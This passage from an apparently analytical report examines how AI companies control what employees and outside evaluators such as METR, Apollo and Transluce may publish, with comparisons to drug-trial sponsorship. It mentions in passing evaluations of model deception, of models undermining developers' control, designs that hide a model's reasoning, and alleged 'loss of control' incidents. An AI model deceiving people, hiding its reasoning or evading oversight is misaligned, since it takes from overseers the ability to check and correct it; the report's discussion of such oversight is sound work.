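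A panel is harder to influence. The author and the company could each choose one member and let those two choose the third, as parties to an arbitration often do. At least one member should come from outside the company and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company could still undermine the panel by withholding evidence or treating its rulings as advice. Meta has accepted binding decisions from outsiders on content moderation, where its Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions to remove individual posts.

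#### Silence as approval

Under a silence rule, a paper counts as approved if reviewers have not objected by a fixed date. This is probably enough for most papers about software, since American drug regulation uses a similar rule even for experiments on patients. A company can normally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

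A reviewer could get around the rule by sending a one-line objection on the last day, or by claiming that the draft was incomplete. To prevent this, the company can require every objection to meet the standard for written reasons, and give reviewers only the first few days to ask for missing material. A manager may also press an author to agree to more time, so the change record should show who asked for the extension and why.

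If papers are approved automatically when a lawyer misses the deadline, a real problem could get through because the lawyer was ill. The company should therefore exclude papers from automatic approval if their authors have reported using personal data or another organisation's confidential material. If the lawyer misses the deadline for one of these papers, it can go to the head of the legal department, who has to respond within a few days.

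#### Publishing without the company's backing

A disclaimer addresses the concern that readers will take the author's opinion for the company's, but not concerns about trade secrets or defamation, where the harm is the same whoever holds the opinion. A company could also write a disclaimer so long and hostile that readers distrust the paper. A single standard sentence like NOAA's avoids this.

Leaving out the company's name is worse for readers, who may not learn that the authors work for a firm with an interest in the result. The authors also lose some of the credit for their work if their own names have to be removed, as happened with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

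Researchers cannot publish much of their most useful work as private individuals. NOAA's rules for private writing apply only to work that scientists prepare without government resources. Under an equivalent rule, an AI researcher could publish an essay or a test of a publicly available chatbot, but not a study of an unreleased model on the company's computers.

### A timetable for one disputed paper

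Suppose a researcher asks her company's chatbot 500 invented questions about insulin and finds that 45 of the answers (9%) could have harmed a patient. Her draft also quotes a real customer's conversation. The company's review process includes written reasons, both kinds of appeal and a silence rule.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The author submits the draft |
| 3 | Reviewers' last chance to ask for missing material passes |
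| 10 | A lawyer objects to the customer's conversation on privacy grounds. A product manager wants the 9% removed because the next version will do better |
| 14 | The author replaces the conversation with an invented example, and the lawyer accepts this. She refuses to remove the 9% |
| 15 | The author appeals to the senior scientist |
| 22 | The scientist keeps the 9% but asks her to state which version she tested and when |
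| 25 | The product manager appeals to the panel |
| 39 | The panel agrees with the scientist |
| 40 | The author submits the paper to a journal |

Without the product manager's objection, the author could have submitted the paper on day 14, after the two weeks that Jeff Dean said Google's reviewers needed. The dispute added 26 days. If the panel had not ruled by day 39, the paper would have been approved automatically, because the lawyer had already cleared the only passage with personal data. An override would have let the author publish even if the panel had ruled against her. She might then have had to give the company another week's notice to prepare a response, which would have taken the process to day 46.

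Researchers in this field often finish their papers hours before a conference deadline, so a forty-day review can make them miss it. A company can avoid some missed deadlines by letting authors submit before the review ends, on condition that they withdraw the paper if the decision goes against them. This works only for conferences that keep submissions confidential during refereeing, which can take months, and not for those that post submissions online immediately.

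The company also must not restart its review whenever a journal asks for revisions. At NOAA, an author who revises a paper for a journal needs a new review only if the data, findings or conclusions have changed significantly.

### Should an author be able to overrule the company?

An author's right to overrule reviewers can change how they behave even if it is seldom used. A product manager who cannot block a paper has to persuade its author by finding an error or suggesting better wording. The right also helps the company, because its researchers' favourable findings become more believable once outsiders know it could not have stopped unfavourable ones.

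Meta's election studies are the closest precedent, since the academics had the final say over the text. But they did not work for Meta and had their own funding and reputations to fall back on, whereas an employee who overrules her employer has to keep working there.

There are good arguments against letting authors overrule a reviewer. Authors make mistakes, and they have a personal interest in publishing because striking papers advance their careers. The company pays for the work and may have to defend it in court. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company that wrongly delays a paper can still release it later. Authors may also disagree with each other, and one of six should not be able to publish the work of the other five against their wishes.

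Most of these problems call for limits on the override, and only some for a company veto. If a paper contains a mistake, the company can publish a correction, as it would for a mistaken paper from a university. Requiring most of the authors to agree to an override, and letting any of them withdraw their name, would deal with the disagreements. Publication can't be undone, which matters a great deal for a patient's medical record but much less for the 9% in the insulin paper, which any customer could have measured.

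A harder objection to answer is that companies would respond by hiring fewer critical researchers or keeping them away from important products. The right to overrule a reviewer wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to papers that have been written. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be, because no AI company appears to have given authors this right. A company could test it in one research group for two years and publish how often authors used it, what the reviewers had objected to, and whether the group's research topics changed.

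#### What an override should not cover

An author should not be able to publish personal data over a lawyer's objection. A stranger whose phone number a model has memorised never agreed to take part in the research and gains nothing from the number's publication. The same applies to a hospital's patient messages or a supplier's chip design. The usual reason for an override is to protect researchers from the company's conflict of interest, and that reason is mostly absent when the company is protecting somebody else, such as a patient. NOAA's protections for research papers likewise exclude proprietary, classified and legally restricted information.

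The company's own trade secrets are a more difficult exception because they involve a real conflict of interest. The company should be able to protect a valuable training method, but not to block a paper by calling every number in it a secret. The panel could decide whether the disputed passage meets the legal definition of a trade secret. If it does, the author would remove it and could publish the rest. The same procedure would work for details that could help an attacker exploit a flaw the company has not yet repaired.

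With these exceptions, the author could overrule a reviewer on wording, interpretation, and true results that the company would prefer not to publish. Reviewers also have the least legal justification for insisting on changes in these areas.

### Can staff use such a right safely?

Few researchers will overrule a reviewer if they expect to lose their jobs for it. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, and a company can also punish an author by cutting her bonus or her access to computing power.

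#### Non-disparagement terms

A contract that forbids criticism of the company can undermine an author's right to overrule a reviewer. According to IBTimes UK, a lifetime ban on such criticism in some Google DeepMind contracts in Britain became public on 21 October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, described it to the BBC. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected disclosures. Kirsch had formally complained about it in September and said that nothing changed.

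Other staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. One told The Washington Post that the public deserved to know about AI's harms and that "often this is the only way that people find out", as quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Google's promises after the protests applied only to people who leave the company, so current staff may still be unable to criticise it.

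There is no public report of Google using the clause against a research paper, but an author cannot be sure how a lawyer would read the clause. A paper reporting that Gemini gives worse medical advice than its rivals criticises a Google product, even if most people would not call a careful comparison of chatbots disparagement. A company that offers an override should therefore state in the contract that a paper published under the override does not breach the confidentiality or non-disparagement terms. An executive's promise is less reliable because a successor might try to withdraw it.

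#### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute was over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, not a paper OpenAI had refused to let them publish. It is relevant because researchers who rely on a right to publish also have to discuss their work with outsiders.

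The investigation began after The Information reported on 1 September that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. According to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of passing secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

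OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgave good-faith mistakes. It did not publish the evidence, and said it generally kept employment matters private.

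The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first. The proposal was that AI companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she had done wrong.

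Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, and disappearing messages made it harder for the three to prove their innocence, but they could not answer an accusation that the company never put in writing. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

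Whatever the truth, the dismissals may have discouraged other staff. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three wrote that abrupt terminations "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. They asked the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, though he is not a neutral witness.

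A researcher preparing a paper may write to a co-author at a university, a journal editor and a developer whose model has the flaw the paper describes. If her company wanted to punish her for the paper, it could search those messages for a breach of confidentiality. Even an honest investigation could look like punishment if it began soon after she overruled a reviewer. The company can reduce both problems by listing in advance which channels staff may use and what they must not share. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind for contact with auditors. Anthropic's agreement with METR already names model architectures as something its employees should not disclose.

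#### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws protect some researchers who report danger or lawbreaking, but they were not written to protect research papers. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

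The Act protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection does not cover reports to journalists, journal editors or outside evaluators such as METR. The Act would probably not protect the researcher who wrote the insulin paper, because she does not work on catastrophic risks and wants to tell the public.

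The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including data protection and, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. It also protects a worker who goes public, normally only after she has reported to the authorities and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in complicated cases. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. Employers cannot remove these rights by contract.

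Suppose a researcher in Paris finds that a chatbot discloses its users' private messages in breach of the GDPR. If she reported this to the regulator and it did nothing for three months, the EU Whistleblower Directive might protect her when she published the finding. It would not protect her for publishing a paper showing that the chatbot was lawful but worse than its competitors. The directive also does not apply to DeepMind's researchers in London, who have to rely on the narrower British law.

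A company can fill part of this gap by borrowing a rule from SB 53. Under the Act, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The employment contract could apply the same test for a year after an author overrules a reviewer, and let the independent panel hear the case. If the company suspected the author of a leak, it could still investigate and dismiss her, but it would have to show the panel its evidence.

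## Publication rights of outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can have stronger publication rights than an employee because it negotiates them before the work begins. Employees accept the company's confidentiality terms when they take the job and depend on the company for their salary. An evaluator such as METR pays its own staff and normally owns the copyright in its reports unless it signs those rights away. It can also refuse to take part, which would be awkward for a company that has promised outside scrutiny. A company may therefore agree by contract not to block an evaluator's report, as Meta did for the academics in its election studies, while keeping control over its own researchers' papers.

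An evaluator who signs a contract with the developer gives up some freedom, since anyone who tests a public chatbot without one can usually publish the results without the developer's permission.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to two people familiar with the talks, the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October, at least towards some evaluators.

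The companies disputed only part of this. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. A company that decides what counts as confidential can still control much of a report without approving the rest.

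OpenAI had also published seven principles for outside assessments on 22 September. One was that the company should have time to fix the problems found before they are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is normal practice for security flaws, but it makes less sense if an evaluator finds that managers ignored the company's safety policy.

### Anthropic's three tiers

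Anthropic announced its own terms on 15 October. According to Reuters, it is creating three levels of access, with different publication rights:

| Tier | Access | Approval needed to publish? | Redactions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Yes | Anthropic can refuse the whole report | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No | Allowed, but the evaluator can dispute them publicly | None named |
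| Third | Similar to an employee's | No | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, whereas an Anthropic employee who reached the same conclusions would have no comparable public guarantee of being able to publish them.

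METR is not allowed to access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can also redact such information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Both CNA and UA.News give these categories as examples, so the full list may be longer.

The exclusion of privileged information could be important. If Anthropic's lawyers commissioned a study of a serious incident, METR might never learn that the study existed, and so would not know to ask for the test results, which privilege does not protect.

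It is also unclear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment included estimates of progress in training methods, which do not obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture. METR began the assessment in August, two months before Anthropic announced the tiers, so an earlier agreement may have applied, and METR's next report should be a better test.

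SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish its review. The company has a good security reason to check such a review for details that could help an attacker, but redacting those details would be enough.

Anthropic says it limited SecureBio's publication rights because new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to establish a working relationship. An evaluator's inexperience is a reason for Anthropic to comment on a draft, but it doesn't explain why the company should be able to stop publication. SecureBio also isn't entirely new, since it had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights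 after the current review, which gives SecureBio an incentive to avoid upsetting the company.

### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a few models, including at least one reserved for internal use, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each team member but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

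Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that a released model deceived users in 3% of tests and an internal one in 12%, it could publish only the first figure, even though the second would be a better warning about the models OpenAI might release next. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

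Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful because OpenAI has legal reasons to worry about unfavourable findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

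Under a more unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need records or OpenAI's confirmation to report this. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

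OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem may well hesitate if the company will learn of the conversation, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

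OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says the access it has is not comparable to that.

The other two agreements reveal less about what the public will learn. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a larger task. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

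Less is known about publication terms at other companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to independent evaluation but, Reuters reports, did not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews. Google and Meta had also taken part in METR's Frontier Risk Report that spring. METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used publicly, according to a repost of METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

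### What evaluators have asked for

Researchers and evaluators set out their own demands on 18 September in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. More than 200 people had signed by mid-October, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Two signatories had dealt with company review themselves. Florian Tramèr co-wrote the extraction paper that Google's lawyers edited, and Miles Brundage had found it hard to publish at OpenAI.

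They want evaluators to have full editorial control. A company could redact findings and evidence only through a time-limited process, and only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. "Time-limited" probably means that the company has a deadline for requesting redactions. It could also mean that redactions expire, which would be more useful to later researchers.

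The signatories also ask that evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They think that evaluators should be able to talk directly to a company's board, and that companies should not sue them or cut their funding for unflattering conclusions. An evaluator should not have other significant business with the company. Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator in September, may not meet that condition. It belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses.

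METR proposed its own conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced the tiers. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's list of approved employees only partly meets the request for interviews, since the people most worried about a problem may not be on it.

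The forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The letter's signatories cite it as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt more widely. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so that readers can more easily compare them with those of other evaluations.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 lets evaluators claim independence they do not have. He says its employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor owns part of them but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

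Some evaluators disclose more than this. In November METR told readers about a staff member who had turned down a job at Anthropic. But readers should not have to rely on evaluators to volunteer such information, and the standard could easily require them to disclose recent job offers.

### The terms compared

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot | The evaluators' letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | None | None over Transluce's whole report, but it cannot publish results on internal-only models | None |
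| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, including customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms exclude redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable | Critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety |
| Time limit | None reported | OpenAI provides for disclosure periods, but Transluce does not state their length | The redaction process must have one |
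| Disclosure of redactions | METR may describe and question them publicly | Transluce and Apollo may explain the effect on their conclusions | Evaluators should disclose their access and terms |
| If the parties disagree | METR can object in public | Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board's safety committee | Evaluators can go directly to the board, and the company must not retaliate |

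The widest ground for redaction is "other non-public information". Embedded evaluators work inside a company to see such information, so the phrase could cover almost everything important they learn. Apollo excludes redactions made merely because a finding is unfavourable, which helps, but OpenAI could still ask it to remove the evidence for such a finding because that evidence is confidential.

Neither company appears to let an independent person decide whether a redaction is justified. METR can complain about a redaction but cannot restore the missing text. Transluce can take its objection to a board committee that oversees OpenAI and will have the full report, so the committee could act on a finding that the public cannot read. But the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so an independent panel like the one that could settle disputes over employees' papers would be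 more neutral.

A fixed time limit matters too, because a long dispute over redactions could make the findings outdated. The evaluator could avoid this with a contract term that lets it publish after 30 days, leaving out only the passages still in dispute.

### The risk of leaks to rivals

According to Reuters, the companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could unintentionally help one company with what they learned at the other. Someone who has learned at Anthropic that a particular training method failed may find it hard to hide this when discussing similar work at OpenAI. AI companies also want to hire people with evaluators' skills, and evaluators who change jobs cannot forget what they have learned.

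The companies discussed having their own employees watch evaluators, and preventing evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An observer would reduce the risk of someone copying files, but would make it harder to hold the private interviews that METR wants. If the ban on working at two laboratories applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer study Anthropic and OpenAI in the same period, and few other organisations have comparable experience. The ban would do much less damage if it applied only to individual employees.

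METR already has some protections of this kind. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules reduce accidental leaks, though an outsider cannot check how well staff follow them. OpenAI's pilot also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

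Fear that evaluators' staff will leak secrets does not justify giving the company control over their reports. A researcher who wanted to pass a training method to a rival could do so without publishing it, so editorial control would not stop them, but limiting who sees the method would. A competitor could also learn the method from the report itself, but to prevent that, the company only needs to redact the details that would help a competitor.

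### Dependence on access

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their outside evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls this a lopsided power dynamic. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for it.

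An evaluator's relationship with a company can affect a report even if the company threatens no one. METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, that its working relationships with the companies had affected which redactions it contested. It described a similar pressure in August, after it investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their joint report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

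METR deserves credit for admitting this, and its concern was reasonable, since a harsh report could leave the public with no outside investigation next time. Still, this may affect readers much as a company edit would, and neither a change record nor a redaction statement would reveal it.

Independent funding only partly protects evaluators from company influence. METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, so no company can cut its budget. But an organisation that studies unreleased models cannot do much of its work if developers stop giving it access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent companies from using future access to influence evaluators. He gives the example of an invented evaluator who writes a favourable report partly to be invited back.

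OpenAI's pilot creates this incentive directly. OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details, and Transluce has to finish its first report in the meantime. During the pilot, OpenAI also decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which at least makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing.

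Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a disinterested critic. Different terms can make sense when evaluators do different work, but they also let a company favour the evaluators it finds easiest to deal with. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, said that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access.

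Anthropic compared METR's position to that of government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. METR is freer in one respect, because it can publish its findings, while bank inspectors generally keep theirs confidential. But a regulator assigns the inspectors, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't replace them.

A contract could give evaluators some of the same security. The company could commit to several assessments in advance, give written reasons if it ended access early, and let the evaluator publish what it had found up to that point. The company would still choose the evaluator, and regulators would have to deal with that separately. The European Union's AI Office asked experts in June for advice on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators of the most powerful models should have, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*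 (2026). Such requirements could exclude an evaluator with close ties to the company, but companies could still pick the most agreeable of the rest unless the regulator assigned the evaluator itself.

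## What has been measured about sponsors' control of research

Disputes like those at Google and OpenAI show that companies sometimes control what researchers publish, but not how often they do so or how much it changes the findings. Researchers in other fields have tried to count such cases. The most thorough counts come from medicine, because anyone planning a clinical trial has to send a detailed plan, called a protocol, to an ethics committee. The protocol often sets out the sponsor's rights over publication, and outsiders can sometimes obtain it years later. AI research does not appear to have a comparable set of records.

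### Publication terms in drug trials

In 2006 Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues reported on 44 protocols for company-initiated trials that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 contained other limits. None of the published trial reports mentioned these terms. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) records that the researchers chose only trials that had led to a publication, so the sample cannot show whether sponsors used their rights to keep trials from being published.

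A larger study did include unpublished trials. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned an agreement about publication, 393 (86%) let the company disapprove papers or at least review them. The researchers first tried to count vetoes and reviews separately, but merged them because the wording was too ambiguous. The 86% therefore includes protocols that only let the company read and comment on a draft.

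In the same study, researchers published 61% of the trials in which the company had such rights and 72% of those in which it had none. This is weak evidence of suppression. The second group had only 39 trials, so the difference could easily be chance, and academics had led most of them. Across all 647 trials, researchers published 60% of both those led by companies and those led by academics. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the investigators whether a company had ever used its rights, and say they cannot tell whether the agreements altered or delayed any paper.

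When the company had a right of review or veto, 74% of the published papers didn't mention any agreement. Another 18 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, although the protocols contained restrictions.

A Danish study separated the different powers. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to obtain documents on 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013:

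| Sponsor's power | Trials (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Review papers before publication | 30 |
| Delay publication | 21 |
| Comment, and the investigators must comply | 13 |
| Comment, but the investigators need not comply | 14 |

Fewer than half of the sponsors that could review a paper could also dictate changes to it. None of the consent forms told patients about any of these limits. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they published the totals but could not give detailed examples.

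#### What medical schools said they would accept

In 2004, Michelle Mello and colleagues asked 122 American medical schools what terms they would accept from drug companies, and 107 took part. *Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) reports that 93% would not let a sponsor block publication and 89% would not let it revise the manuscript, but 96% would accept a review with a time limit. Half would let the company write the article, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*.

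It seems odd that schools would let sponsors write a paper but not revise it. Administrators may have assumed that an academic author could still correct a company's draft, but that a right to revise would let the company decide the final text.

These answers may be consistent with the European protocols, although they look much stricter. Almost every school would accept a time-limited review, which Kasenda's team would have counted as a company right. Mello's team also asked administrators what they would approve, but did not see the contracts they signed.

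#### Who analyses the data

A company that analyses the data and drafts the paper has less need for a right to change it later. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined the 200 most recent late-stage trials in leading medical journals that were fully funded by a company and had at least one academic author. Academics took part in the data analysis in only 79 of them, according to Research Professional News' *Academics often excluded from analysis of industry funded trials* (2018). The researchers also surveyed 80 lead academic authors, who generally found working with companies beneficial, though some reported a loss of academic freedom, according to The Scientist's *Industry Partners Extensively Involved in Trials They Fund*.

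Rasmussen's study recorded who did the work and did not test whether the results were wrong. Company statisticians may be better at the analysis than the doctors who recruited the patients. But an academic who has not analysed the data will find it hard to object when the company proposes a milder conclusion.

Researchers have also compared internal documents with published papers. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials* finds that 40 of 44 trial articles failed to list someone who qualified as an author, counting people who were only thanked in the acknowledgements. In 31 trials, the missing authors included statisticians. In another study, half of 34 protocols for commercial trials contained redactions, compared with 2 of 36 for non-commercial ones, according to the Journal for Clinical Studies. The redactions were most common in the sections on how researchers would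 measure patients' outcomes and side effects, and on whether the sponsor could see data during the trial. These are the sections a critical reader would most want to see. Gøtzsche, a long-standing critic of the drug industry, said his team could find no legitimate reason for the redactions, though a company might have given one.

### Medicine's rules and whether they worked

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit leading medical journals, issued guidelines in September 2001 to limit sponsors' control of research. By 2015 it advised authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data or their ability to publish "independently when and where they choose". Editors may refuse a paper if the sponsor has claimed control over the authors' right to publish.

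Researchers at Duke University surveyed 108 institutions between November 2001 and January 2002, according to California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds* (2002). At the typical institution, only 1% of agreements guaranteed that a multi-hospital study's authors could see all its data, according to Duke Health. The survey began about two months after the conflict-of-interest guidelines appeared, so it mostly measured practice before they could have had much effect.

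Later counts are a better test, and they show little improvement:

| Trials approved | Country | Share with publication limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | Denmark | 40 of 44 (91%) |
| 2004 | Denmark | 41 of 44 (93%) |
| 2012–13 | Denmark | 29 of 32 fully funded by industry (91%) |

The table may hide some progress because it counts every limit the same way, so the percentages would not change if many sponsors had given up a veto and kept only a 30-day review. The samples are also small, and Gøtzsche co-wrote both studies, though Kasenda's separate team found similar terms elsewhere in Europe and in Canada.

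Disclosure may have improved a little. None of the reports on the 1994–95 trials mentioned the sponsor's rights, whereas a quarter of the papers in Kasenda's sample mentioned some agreement about publication. But the editors' rule depends largely on authors describing their contracts accurately. In Kasenda's sample, 25 papers suggested unrestricted publication rights, and the trial protocols contradicted 18 of them. An AI conference that asked authors whether their employer had reviewed a paper would have the same problem unless it sometimes asked to see the agreement.

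Kasenda and colleagues accept some restrictions on publication, such as a temporary delay for a patent application. They also think one hospital may have to wait until the whole trial is complete before publishing its share of the data. They do not accept a general reference to confidentiality as a sufficient reason.

### Central banks' studies of their own policy

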